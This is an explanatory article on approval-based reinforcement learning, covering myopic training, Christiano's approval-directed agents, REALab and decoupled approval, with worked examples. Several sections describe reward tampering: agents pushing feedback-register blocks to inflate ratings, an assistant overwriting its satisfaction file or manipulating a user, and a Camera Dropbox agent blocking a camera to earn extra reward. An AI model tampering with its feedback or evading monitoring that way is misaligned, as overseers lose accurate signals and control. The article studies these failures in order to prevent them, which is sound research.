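# Synthetic approval signals in reinforcement learning experiments

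## Approval as a training signal, and why experiments replace the person

A synthetic approver is a computer program that rates an agent's actions in a reinforcement learning experiment, in place of the human supervisor who would rate them in actual use. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. The feedback usually scores what has just happened, but in approval-based methods it expresses a supervisor's judgement of whether an action was a good idea, including its later consequences. Researchers study these methods partly because they remove some of the incentives to misbehave that ordinary training creates. In the experiments, the supervisor is often a program whose ratings are accurate by construction.

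### Reward, return and action value

The learner in reinforcement learning is an *agent*. At each step the agent finds itself in a *state* (a description of its situation) and picks an *action*. Its rule for picking, which may involve chance, is its *policy*, written π. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a *reward*, which is a number. Ordinary training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the rewards that lie further ahead:

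r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Distant rewards count nearly as much as near ones when γ is close to 1, and only the first term is left when γ = 0.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. That definition is incomplete until someone specifies how the agent will behave afterwards. Q^π assumes that the agent goes on following policy π, while Q* assumes that every later choice is the best one available. If s′ is the next state and a′ the next action,

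Q^π(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γQ^π(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π

Q*(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)], with the maximum taken over a′

Suppose a student can either study or watch a film on the evening before an exam. Studying has a reward of −1 and watching the film has a reward of 2. In the morning, the student can either stay in bed, for a reward of 0, or sit the exam, for a reward of 9 after studying and 2 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9.

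| Action tonight | Reward tonight | Q^π, if the student always stays in bed | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | −1 | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |
| Watch a film | 2 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |

If the student is certain to stay in bed in the morning, the film is the better choice because studying would be wasted effort. Studying is clearly better if the student will choose well in the morning. The two kinds of action value can therefore rank the same two actions in opposite orders, so anyone advising the student has to decide which morning behavior to assume.

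### What approval is

Approval is a supervisor's rating of an action in a given state, and it already takes the action's later consequences into account. A parent may approve of a child studying tonight instead of watching a film because studying will help the child later. An instantaneous reward would be higher for the film, because it measures only how pleasant the evening is.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, write approval as a function δ(s, a) and require only that δ(s, a₁) be greater than δ(s, a₂) if the supervisor prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s. In the student example, ratings of 7.1 for studying and 3.8 for the film meet this requirement, and so do ratings of 1 and 0. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter interprets approval more narrowly as an *advantage*, the long-term value of an action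 relative to the average action in that state. If the student is equally likely to do either, the average of 7.1 and 3.8 is 5.45, and the ratings become 1.65 for studying and −1.65 for the film.

Comparison between two behaviours is another kind of feedback, and the one most people associate with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person looks at two answers to the same question, or two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. The training procedure fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent then maximises that reward. Because both behaviours are finished, the person can see how each one ended, whereas someone approving a single action has to forecast what it will lead to.

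The supervisor has already forecast the consequences of each action, so the agent should not do so again. Suppose a prize worth 10 lies two steps away by the direct route and five steps away by a detour, with no discounting. A supervisor who rates each step by the return still to come gives every step on either route a 10. An agent trained to maximise the sum of its ratings would collect 20 on the direct route and 50 on the detour, so it would learn to delay the prize as long as possible. The remedy is *myopic optimisation*, which trains each action only on its immediate feedback (γ = 0). Uesato and colleagues point out that an off-the-shelf algorithm can do this once approval replaces the reward.

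Short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted behaviour. A student who takes the more approved action each time will study and then get up for the exam. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a choice about where an agent's foresight comes from. In ordinary training, it comes from optimisation over whole sequences of actions, which can arrive at plans that no person understands. In myopic training on approval, it comes from the supervisor.

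Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained on approval would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. Even top players at first mistook it for a blunder. Approval also leads to good results only if choosing the most approved action at every step maximises the *true return*, the total reward for the intended task. This condition may be called the accuracy assumption.

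### Where the idea came from

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach a machine quickly. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which a trainer watches the agent act and sends positive or negative signals. The agent fits a model of those signals and picks the action the model predicts the trainer will rate highest. It ignores the return, on the assumption that the trainer already takes each action's long-term implications into account. In the terms used on the UT Austin project page, TAMER values actions with a discount factor of 0.

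Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, whereas the closest comparable self-taught learner had needed 120 games to reach 50. The human ratings made learning faster, but the agents' best performance was far below that of other programs, which cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games of practice.

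Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents out of concern for safety. In a 2014 essay, which survives in several copies including Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagined a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with giving a system a goal and letting it pursue outcomes. He argued that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, whereas an agent whose overseer rates carelessly behaves listlessly and somebody notices. His argument is about incentives, and he gave no experiments to support it.

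Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur acts on predictions of what Hugh would say. One person could therefore oversee many agents. The predicted ratings could also be those of a Hugh with far more time, computing power and assistance than the real one has. Christiano conceded, however, that the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, because an action has to look good to both.

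He also saw that the size of a rating can matter as well as the order. Say Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives. If a safe crossing earns 1, waiting earns 0.9 and driving into the river earns −1,000, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9 and Arthur waits. (The figures in the second case are only for illustration; Christiano's advice was to make ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are.)

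### When the rating changes on its way to the learner

So far the agent has received exactly the rating the supervisor gave. In Shah's example of how this can fail, a personal assistant occasionally asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file, and later trains on the file. Ordinary training rewards the assistant for overwriting the file with top marks. The user's actual answer is the *true feedback*, and what the learner reads from the file is the *observed feedback*. *Tampering* is behaviour that makes the two differ.

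Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) formalize this in *REALab*. In state s, the agent takes an action and submits a query k, which under approval feedback is the action it wants rated. The supervisor returns the true feedback d = δ(s, k), but the learner receives c(s′, k, d), where c is a *corruption function* and s′ is the state after the agent has acted. Because s′ depends on the action just taken, an action can alter the rating the learner receives for it. Most simulated environments prevent this by sending the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption, and they doubt that it will hold in many important applications, particularly those where people provide the feedback.

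The definition covers influence over the supervisor as well as over files and wires. An assistant that got its user hooked on games, and so made the user's wishes easier to satisfy, would be tampering. The true feedback in that case is what the user would have said before any manipulation. The definition also does not require intent. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to separate an agent that tampers from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism working, so they measure the size of the discrepancy and compare it across agents.

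Myopic optimisation deals with part of the problem. An agent trained only on the feedback for its current action gains nothing by preparing to tamper later, and Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim. But if a single action raises its own observed rating, myopic training will still reinforce it. Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval against this remaining incentive, using a program to supply the ratings. Decoupled approval trains the agent on the rating of a *query action* sampled independently of the action it takes.

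### Why a program does the rating

The obvious reason is time. Most training runs in that study lasted roughly 100 million steps. A person rating one step every second, day and night, would need about 3.2 years for one run, or nearly fourteen years working eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The main comparison included five agents that learned from approval, and the published figures average two runs of each, so rating all ten runs around the clock would take about 32 years. By comparison, Knox and Stone (2009) told the Tetris trainers in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of the real experiment. One run of 100 million ratings would fill about 111,000 of those fifteen-minute sessions.

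Training with human approval can require far less than this sum. Many of the runs stopped improving long before the end, and a learner that generalises well does not need a rating at every step. Uesato and colleagues cite approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D Minecraft levels from less than fifteen minutes of human feedback. They ran their own agents for so long to see what behaviour each algorithm settles into, and human raters are too expensive for that kind of experiment.

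Repeatability is a further reason, although Uesato and colleagues do not mention it. A fixed program always gives the same rating to the same action in the same state, whichever algorithm is being trained and whichever laboratory runs the experiment. A person's feedback can change over time. In the 2008 Tetris experiment, the amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think they could teach the agent any more. If those trainers had been used to compare two algorithms, it would have been hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the algorithms or from how much teaching each one received.

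A program also lets the experimenter change one thing at a time, including the amount of error in the ratings, which a human rater could not set on request. In one of their environments, Farquhar and colleagues started from accurate ratings and added increasingly strong noise while holding the rest of the set-up fixed.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish the feedback an agent learns from and the true return on which the experimenter evaluates it. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute the true return exactly, even with human raters. Knox and Stone, for example, could count cleared lines whoever was doing the training. With an accurate synthetic approver, the experimenter also knows that the ratings were correct when given. If the agent then does badly, the experimenter can look for the fault in the learning algorithm or in what happened to the ratings before they reached the agent, whereas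 with a human rater the advice itself might have been poor.

Each of these advantages comes from leaving out something that a human supervisor would bring. A human rater will get tired, misjudge some consequences and rate far fewer actions, and the agent may be able to influence that person in ways it could not influence a fixed program. Uesato and colleagues note that outside the simulator, in tasks with no programmed reward or approval function, the signal would have to come from human evaluation. It is unclear which conclusions drawn with a synthetic approver would still hold with a human one.

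## The accuracy assumption and an approver built to satisfy it

An agent trained on approval can earn a low return because it tampered with its ratings or because it faithfully followed bad advice from its approver. Uesato and colleagues wanted to study tampering, so they ruled out bad advice with the accuracy assumption.

A policy is *approval-optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected approval in any state. The accuracy assumption is that the supervisor knows the environment well enough that every approval-optimal policy also maximises the true return.

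The theorems of Uesato and colleagues do not require approval to be accurate. They show that decoupled approval steers an agent towards the most approved actions, whatever those are, under certain conditions on how the feedback can change in transit. If a supervisor approved of walking into walls, the agent would learn to walk into walls. Only the accuracy assumption connects approval to the intended task. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave the problem of obtaining accurate approval from people to future work. For their experiments, they built an approver that satisfied the assumption.

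### Good advice over an unreliable channel

Feedback can differ from what the designer wants because the supervisor gives the wrong feedback, or because the right feedback changes before the learner receives it. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning rules out the first problem with an accurate feedback assumption and the second with a secure feedback assumption. Neither assumption implies the other. In the notation of corruption functions, accuracy concerns how δ relates to the true return, and security holds if the agent's actions cannot make c change a rating.

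Their example of an AI economist shows both kinds of failure. The system manages an economy, and its reward combines unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. Even a long list of indicators will probably omit something important, which the system may then sacrifice to improve the rest. That would be *reward gaming*, caused by the feedback the designers chose. Even if the list were perfect, the system could tamper with the feedback by influencing how surveys count the unemployed, so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. Kumar and colleagues assume accurate feedback and weaken only the security assumption to study tampering separately.

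A simulation makes it easy to provide feedback that is accurate but not secure. In REALab, the program that supplies feedback is called a feedback provider. It can't send ratings directly to the learner, so it stores each one in the simulated room, usually as the distance between two blocks. Suppose it rates an action at 4, and in the same step the agent pushes one of the blocks 20 units further away. The learner then reads 24. The rating was correct when the program issued it, but the agent changed it before the learner read it.

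### When the order of the ratings is enough

The accuracy assumption holds if, in every state s, each available action a that maximises the approval δ(s, a) also maximises Q*(s, a). An agent that always takes a most approved action then earns V*(s), the highest expected return available from s. An action with the highest Q* achieves this return if the agent acts optimally from the next state onwards. The agent does so because the most approved action in each later state also has the highest Q*, through to the end of the episode.

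The condition has to cover *each* of the most approved actions because actions can tie for the highest approval. If a supervisor gives every action a 0, every policy is approval-optimal, including the worst one. A tie between two equally good actions does no harm.

The condition is otherwise lenient. The supervisor can confuse the third-best action with the fourth, and its ratings can be on any scale. But the condition is stricter than necessary, because bad ratings in a state that the agent never reaches do no harm.

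This assumes that the agent can choose separately in every state, as it could if its policy were a table with one row per state. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves its choice in one may worsen its choice in another. If the network cannot choose correctly in every state, training will favour the compromise with the highest average approval, which depends on the sizes of the ratings as well as their order.

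Imagine a driving network that can learn to handle a cliff-edge bend or to pick the faster lane, but not both. A mistake at the bend does 100 units of harm, and each trip has one such bend. A mistake about the lane does 1 unit of harm, and each trip has ten lane choices. If the supervisor always gives 1 to the right action and 0 to the wrong one, neglecting the bend loses 1 point of approval per trip and neglecting the lanes loses 10, so the network will learn to pick lanes. If the supervisor ranks the actions in the same order but makes the gaps between ratings match the harm, neglecting the bend loses 100 points and the network will learn to handle the bend instead.

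Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, raise this problem for methods that train a machine to copy an expert. Some of these methods count every disagreement with the expert equally. For example, if a car drives straight off a cliff, the expert would hold the wheel straight from then on, which is easy to copy, so a learner that minimises disagreements may learn to drive off the cliff. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate of each action's long-term consequences can improve the result.

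Uesato and colleagues claim a similar advantage for approval over plain imitation. A supervisor can give nearly equal ratings where the choice hardly matters, so training concentrates on the choices that do. This requires more of the supervisor than the accuracy assumption does, since someone who always knows the best action may have little idea how much worse the others are.

### Which future the rating assumes

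Action values have a natural scale, but there is more than one kind. A simplified version of Unlock Door, the main task in the decoupled approval study, shows the difference. In the full task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to take the small apples first.

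In the simplified version, the agent makes one choice at the start. It can eat a small apple, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or go through the door, which gives no reward now but lets it try to collect the large apple on the next step. If it misses the large apple, the episode ends with no reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is still so unskilled that it would collect the large apple only 5% of the time.

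| Action | Q* | Q* minus the average of the two | Q^π for the clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small apple | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Door | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | +4 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 |

A supervisor who rates by Q* will recommend the door, while one who rates by Q^π will recommend the small apple. Both recommend the door once the agent collects the large apple more than one time in nine, because the door is then worth more than 1 under the agent's current policy.

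Which advice is better depends on whether the agent can learn to collect the large apple reliably. The supervisor also rates what the agent does behind the door, and if those ratings teach it to collect the apple, going through the door was the right habit. But if the agent can never learn this, rating by Q* will keep sending it through the door for an average discounted return of 0.45, when it could have had 1.

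Ross and Bagnell describe the same failure in their own method, AggreVaTe, which trains a learner on the long-term cost of each action if an expert takes over afterwards. In their example, an expert driver takes a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side instead of a longer, safe one. No policy available to the learner can drive the narrow road without falling, but the expert's costs make that road look better. The learner therefore takes it and eventually goes over the edge, although it could have learned to take the long road. Ross and Bagnell call such cases pathological and attribute them to an expert who is much better than the learner can become.

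An agent's total loss, compared with perfect play, is the discounted sum of what it gives up at each state it visits, measured in Q*. In the apple example, eating the small apple gives up 9 − 1 = 8 at once. Going through the door gives up nothing at the first step, and then an average of 9.5 behind the door, or 8.55 after discounting. The door is therefore slightly worse for the clumsy agent. Myopic training compares only the first-step losses, 8 and 0, so it does not account for the large mistakes this agent makes behind the door.

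Uesato and colleagues note that their approval signal approximates Q*, although it should ideally approximate Q^π for the current policy. The penalty for an action should reflect how much reward the agent will lose by taking it, given how the agent actually behaves. Ordinary policy-gradient training on rewards optimises for Q^π directly. A supervisor could do so only by revising the ratings as the agent changed, which Uesato and colleagues suspect people would find unnatural. They did not test how much the difference between Q* and Q^π matters. Experiments with human trainers have examined which value people's ratings resemble.

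Rating by Q^π has a drawback, which they do not discuss. The clumsy agent would learn to eat the small apple, which ends the episode, so it would seldom go through the door and get the practice it needs. Advice that is accurate for the agent's present skill could therefore keep it from reaching the large apple. It seems better to rate by Q^π when the agent's mistakes are permanent, and by Q* when the agent will soon outgrow them.

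Supervisors might also rate an action by what they themselves could achieve after it. A supervisor who collects the large apple half the time would value the door at 4.5. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest ways to construct approval, but also the most restrictive, because the supervisor must be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect it will often be better for the supervisor to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent then does.

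Using a stronger player's values in place of the learner's is a common compromise. Ross and Bagnell note that SEARN, an earlier imitation method, calls for the long-term costs of the learner's current policy, but that people usually use the expert's instead.

### Building the approver

Uesato and colleagues began with a version of each task in which the true reward reaches the learner directly, so that no block can alter it. On this version they trained R2D2, a Q-learning agent whose neural network estimates the value of every available action from what the agent observes. They then used the trained network, without further training, as the supervisor in the version where feedback passes through the blocks. When an agent submits a query action k in state s, the program computes

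δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

where |A| is the number of available actions. In words, the rating is the network's value for the query action minus its average value over all actions. The agent under test trains on these ratings with its discount factor set to 0.

Q-learning trains the network to approximate Q*, so a well-trained network should give its highest value to the best action, or to one nearly as good. Subtracting the same average from every action's value in a state doesn't change their order. The ratings therefore satisfy the sufficient condition for accuracy to the extent that the network has learned Q*.

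Uesato and colleagues give the formula for centring the ratings without explaining the choice. A plausible reason is that early in an episode many apples still lie ahead, so every action has a high value and the differences between them are small. Suppose two actions are worth 14.0 and 14.2. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probability of each rated action in proportion to its rating, so uncentred ratings of about 14 would strongly raise the probability of whichever action was rated. The centred ratings are −0.1 and +0.1, which lower the probability of the worse action and raise that of the better one.

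The large pushes would cancel out in the long run. If b is a number added to every rating in a state, its contribution to the expected update is

b Σₖ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = b ∇Σₖ π(k | s) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Centring therefore leaves the expected update as it was and, in cases like this one, makes individual updates much less noisy. It also preserves the gap between any two actions, which is 8 in the apple example before and after. Dividing each gap by its own size would have thrown away the information about which states matter most.

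Centred ratings closely resemble the advantages in Rohin Shah's reading of approval. An advantage is usually measured from the average under the agent's own policy, whereas this formula weights all actions equally. If an agent already goes through the door 90% of the time, the average under its policy is 8.2, and the advantages are −7.2 for the small apple and +0.8 for the door, which are still 8 apart.

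The agent still needs myopic training after centring. The best action's rating is never negative, so an agent that maximised the sum of ratings could still gain by prolonging the episode.

Uesato and colleagues used almost the same method on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. They trained a Q-learning agent on uncorrupted feedback and used it as the approver for the agents under test.

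The recipe depends on having a reward that describes the intended task correctly. Farquhar and colleagues could not assume this in Camera Dropbox, a grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each block that goes in, and the episode ends if a camera detects a block going in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two blocks and receive a reward of 2. A network trained to maximise that reward would approve of blocking the camera. They instead chose a policy that behaved as intended, computed its value function, and added this to the immediate reward. They could do this because they already knew what good behaviour looked like. Later work has continued to use this kind of approval as the reference case. For example, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares it with noisy and learned approvers.

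### What the network has that a person would lack

The network's main advantage over a human supervisor is that it has seen far more of the game. Its ratings come from roughly 100 million steps of experience in the same task, with the correct reward at every step.

The network also rates actions that people would struggle to judge. The agent controls an avatar in a three-dimensional room, and a single movement may barely affect the eventual number of apples. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it less natural to supervise a robot's individual motor commands than its choice of where to go. Decoupled approval makes judging harder still, because the supervisor has to rate a query action that the agent may not have taken, and must imagine what would have followed. The network can rate that action as easily as the one taken, because it outputs a value for every action at once.

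The approver has the further advantage of rating everything in one unit, expected reward. A learner can therefore directly compare a gap of 0.2 at the start of an episode with a gap of 8 at the door when it has to trade one mistake against another. Human supervisors would have to keep their own scale steady from one state to the next to allow the same comparison.

However, the network has no better view of the room than the agent does, because in the value advice experiments that Kumar and colleagues describe, the program rates actions from the agent's own first-person observation. Ideally that observation would also pass through objects the agent can disturb, but a pair of blocks can hold only one number, so it goes directly to the program. The agent therefore cannot forge the observation the approver receives. It can still choose where to look, and Kumar and colleagues point out that an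 observation may misrepresent the room depending on the agent's line of sight.

The construction is somewhat circular. To get a supervisor for an agent that cannot rely on secure rewards, the experimenters first train a network on secure rewards. Anyone who could do this in a real application would already have a good policy and no need to train another. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the network as a stand-in for a person and the agent's goal as learning to do the task without it. Experimenters may put any information into the feedback provider, including the optimal policy, on the grounds that real supervisors also know things the agent does not, but putting the optimal policy into the agent "would defeat the point".

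I think of the circularity as harmless for one purpose only.

An experiment built this way can show whether a learner learns from good advice delivered through a channel it can interfere with, but not where the good advice would come from.

The approver's network learned from the states that its own agent visited. A different agent may reach other states, for instance by dragging a block into a corner. The ratings are probably least reliable there, which would make the label "accurate by construction" only approximately true.

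### When the ratings are only nearly right

A classical result limits the damage that approximate ratings can do. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If every estimate is within ε of Q*, the agent's expected discounted return falls short of the optimum by at most

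2ε / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the task's discount factor, not the 0 used in myopic training. The bound also applies to centred ratings, because adding the same constant to every rating in a state does not change which action is rated highest. The ratings only need to be within ε of Q* after a suitable constant is added in each state.

*Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short modern version of the proof. In the state where the agent's loss is greatest, L, the agent prefers some action b to the best action a. The estimate for b is at most ε too high and the estimate for a at most ε too low, so b is worse than a by at most 2ε if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Later mistakes add a loss of at most L from the next state onwards, which discounting reduces to γL. Hence L ≤ 2ε + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

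With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. An error worth one-twentieth of a small apple could in principle lead to a loss equal to the value of the large apple.

A loss that big is possible. Suppose a task has a single state and never ends. Action a gives a reward of 0.1 each time and action b gives none. The best policy always takes a, for a discounted return of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so Q* is 10 for a and 9.9 for b. An approver that gives both actions 9.95 is wrong by only 0.05 on each. But an agent that breaks the tie in favour of b will take b at every step and get a return of 0 instead of 10.

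The loss reaches the bound only if the errors are as large as possible and point in opposite directions for the two actions, the true gap between the actions is no more than 2ε, and the agent faces such a choice at every step forever. In the apple example the gap is 8, so errors smaller than 4 cannot change the agent's choice and cause no loss. If the episode is short, or most of its choices are obvious or unimportant, the actual loss will be far below the bound.

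Ross and Bagnell prove a guarantee that depends on the average error instead of the largest. After enough rounds of training, their learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T times an average excess cost per decision, where T is the number of decisions. This average is the lowest that any policy available to the learner could achieve on the states encountered in training. A single bad estimate in a rarely visited state hardly affects this average. In the narrow-road example the average is large, so the guarantee does not rule out the fall.

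The value of ε is also hard to determine. Singh and Yee point out that computing it requires the optimal values, which the network was supposed to find. One can instead get an upper limit on ε by measuring how much the estimates change after one more round of exact updating and dividing the largest change by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.05 guarantees only that ε is at most 5, and the bound on the loss becomes 1,000, which is no use in a task where a good episode earns about 15.

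Discounting creates a separate problem, because an agent can fail completely at a task and still have a small discounted loss. If the large apple is 500 steps away and γ is 0.99, an agent that never fetches it loses 10 points of total return but only about 0.07 of discounted return. Singh and Yee warn of this problem in general for tasks whose sole aim is to reach a goal. It matters here because Uesato and colleagues state the accuracy assumption for discounted returns in their theory but evaluate their agents on total return.

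The performance of the agent that supplied the network is more direct evidence. Apart from random exploration, this agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, as a perfect follower of the ratings would. It averaged 14.8 on Unlock Door, more than the large apple alone is worth. Uesato and colleagues treated its performance as the ideal for the approval-trained agents, and in the small random problems they counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of its approver's return. These comparisons measure how well an agent learns from its ratings, even if the ratings fall somewhat short of Q*.

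## What the decoupled approval experiments did and found

Uesato and colleagues tested whether agents trained on accurate but insecure ratings would learn to tamper, and whether decoupled approval would prevent it.

### Ratings stored in blocks

A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, consists of states, actions, rules for how episodes start and how states change, a reward function and a discount factor. A *corrupt feedback MDP* adds the queries an agent may submit, the feedback a supervisor may return, and the corruption function c, which turns true feedback into observed feedback.

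This list deliberately omits the supervisor's rating function δ. Kumar and colleagues distinguish an environment designer, who fixes the task and the true reward, from an agent designer, who chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback it learns from, including δ. An experimenter can therefore replace rewards with approval, or one approver with another, and still judge every agent by the same true return.

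In REALab, c follows from the physics of a simulated room, whereas in a purely mathematical model somebody has to invent it. Kumar and colleagues built the room with the game engine Unity. Each rating is held in a *register*, which consists of a base block and an offset block. Writing a number places the offset block at that distance from the base block's original position. Reading returns the current distance between the two blocks.

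How long an error lasts depends on which block the agent pushes. If it pushes the offset block, the next write puts the block back in place and the error disappears. If it pushes the base block 20 units away from the offset block, every later rating reads 20 too high until the episode ends, so a 3 reads as 23. Kumar and colleagues wanted registers to cover both a user who misreports an opinion once and a user whose preferences have changed for good.

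In Unlock Door, the registers stand in the same room as the apples, which the agent has a limited time to collect. The registers play no part in the task, and an agent can collect every apple without finding out that the registers' blocks can be moved. In several REALab experiments, agents did not explore enough to discover tampering when the registers were too far away, so Kumar and colleagues had to tune the distance between registers and apples by hand. An agent's tampering rate in REALab therefore depends partly on where the experimenters put the blocks, and comparing two agents in the same room is more informative than looking at either agent's rate alone.

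### How the corruption cancels

No algorithm can cope with every corruption function. If c replaces each rating with a 7, the learner finds out nothing about what the supervisor wants. Uesato and colleagues restrict their theory to *additive, query-independent* corruption, which has the form

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

The amount added can depend on the state the agent has just produced, but not on the action it asked about. For example, a button could add 10 to whatever score arrives next.

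Ordinary approval training asks about the action the agent takes, so k = a. The observed rating is then δ(s, a) + c(s′), and because a influences s′, myopic training favours the action with the highest value of

δ(s, a) + E[c(s′) | s, a]

Tampering can earn the highest expected rating even when it isn't certain to succeed. If stepping towards a block raises the chance of a 20-point shift by 5 percentage points, the step gains 1 point of expected rating. This outweighs any approval gap smaller than 1 point, and the approval for most single movements in a large room probably differs by less than that.

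A supervisor could prevent this by rating each action before it happens. In a scheme that Uesato and colleagues call Human-in-the-loop Approval, the agent sends the supervisor a description of its proposed action and acts only after receiving a rating. The action therefore cannot corrupt its own rating, but the scheme is impractical because the agent has to wait for the supervisor each time.

Decoupled approval gives much the same protection without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. It may still tamper with the rating, but that rating applies to the action it asked about, so the agent gets no special credit for tampering.

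For policy gradients, the update after each step is

θ ← θ + α · c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) · ∇log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, α is the step size, and ∇log π(k | s) is the change in θ that makes the query action more likely. This is the usual policy-gradient rule except that k need not be the action taken. With additive, query-independent corruption, the average update is

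E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)]

The second line holds because the action and the query are sampled independently. The corruption depends on the action and the gradient depends on the query, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. The average of ∇log π is zero, by the same identity that makes it harmless to subtract the average from an approver's ratings. This leaves the update the agent would have received if nobody had touched the blocks. In ordinary approval training, the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action, so the second line does not follow.

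Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-action task. The supervisor rates the desired action 1 and the tampering action 0. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives on that step. The agent takes the tampering action with probability p.

| Training method | Average observed rating of the desired action | Average observed rating of the tampering action |
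|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 10p | 10p |

In ordinary training, tampering gets a rating 9 points higher than the desired action. In decoupled training, both ratings rise with p, the probability of tampering, but the desired action always stays exactly 1 point ahead. If a single number z sets the log-odds of tampering, the average update to z is proportional to 9p(1 − p) in ordinary training and to −p(1 − p) in decoupled training. The same approver's advice therefore makes tampering more likely in ordinary training and less likely in decoupled training.

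The corruption cancels only on average, however. If the agent tampers half the time, each rating includes either 0 or 10 points of corruption, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner then needs about 200 ratings of each action before a true gap of 1 is twice as large as its standard error. Decoupling removes the bias from the ratings but requires more data, which is easy to overlook when a simulated approver can answer 100 million queries.

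The theorem also concerns only the direction of the average update. Uesato and colleagues prove that each average update raises approval when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies. They don't prove that a neural network will converge on the most approved actions, and there is no such proof for ordinary policy gradients either.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version keeps a running estimate of each action's observed rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the query independently is not enough to protect this version. For any fixed policy, the desired action still gets better ratings on average, but the policy changes during training and the estimates mix ratings from different periods.

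Suppose that in the two-action task an agent tampers with probability 0.9 for half its training and 0.1 for the other half. It draws its queries with the same probabilities as its actions.

| Action queried | Average rating while mostly tampering | Average rating while mostly behaving | Average of all ratings received | Average with equal weight on each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
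| Tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

The desired action is 1 point better in both periods, but the tampering action has a far higher overall average. This is because the agent asks about tampering mainly during the period when it tampers, and ratings of every action are inflated then. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding. The current policy influences both what the agent does and what it asks about, so the two are correlated across training.

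The plots of the learned values show a sawtooth pattern. While the agent is mostly tampering, its occasional queries about the desired action return inflated ratings, so the estimate for that action climbs until it overtakes the estimate for tampering. The agent then switches to the desired action, which stops the corruption. Ratings of the desired action drop to about 1, and its estimate falls sharply. The estimate for tampering stays high because the agent rarely asks about it, so the agent soon switches back to tampering.

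The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the step size by the probability of the query. A rating for an action queried 10% of the time then moves that action's estimate nine times as far as a rating for one queried 90% of the time. This has the same effect as the equal weighting in the table. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference between the supervisor's true ratings. Policy gradients need no added correction because their update uses ∇log π(k | s), which equals ∇π(k | s) divided by π(k | s) and so already includes the division.

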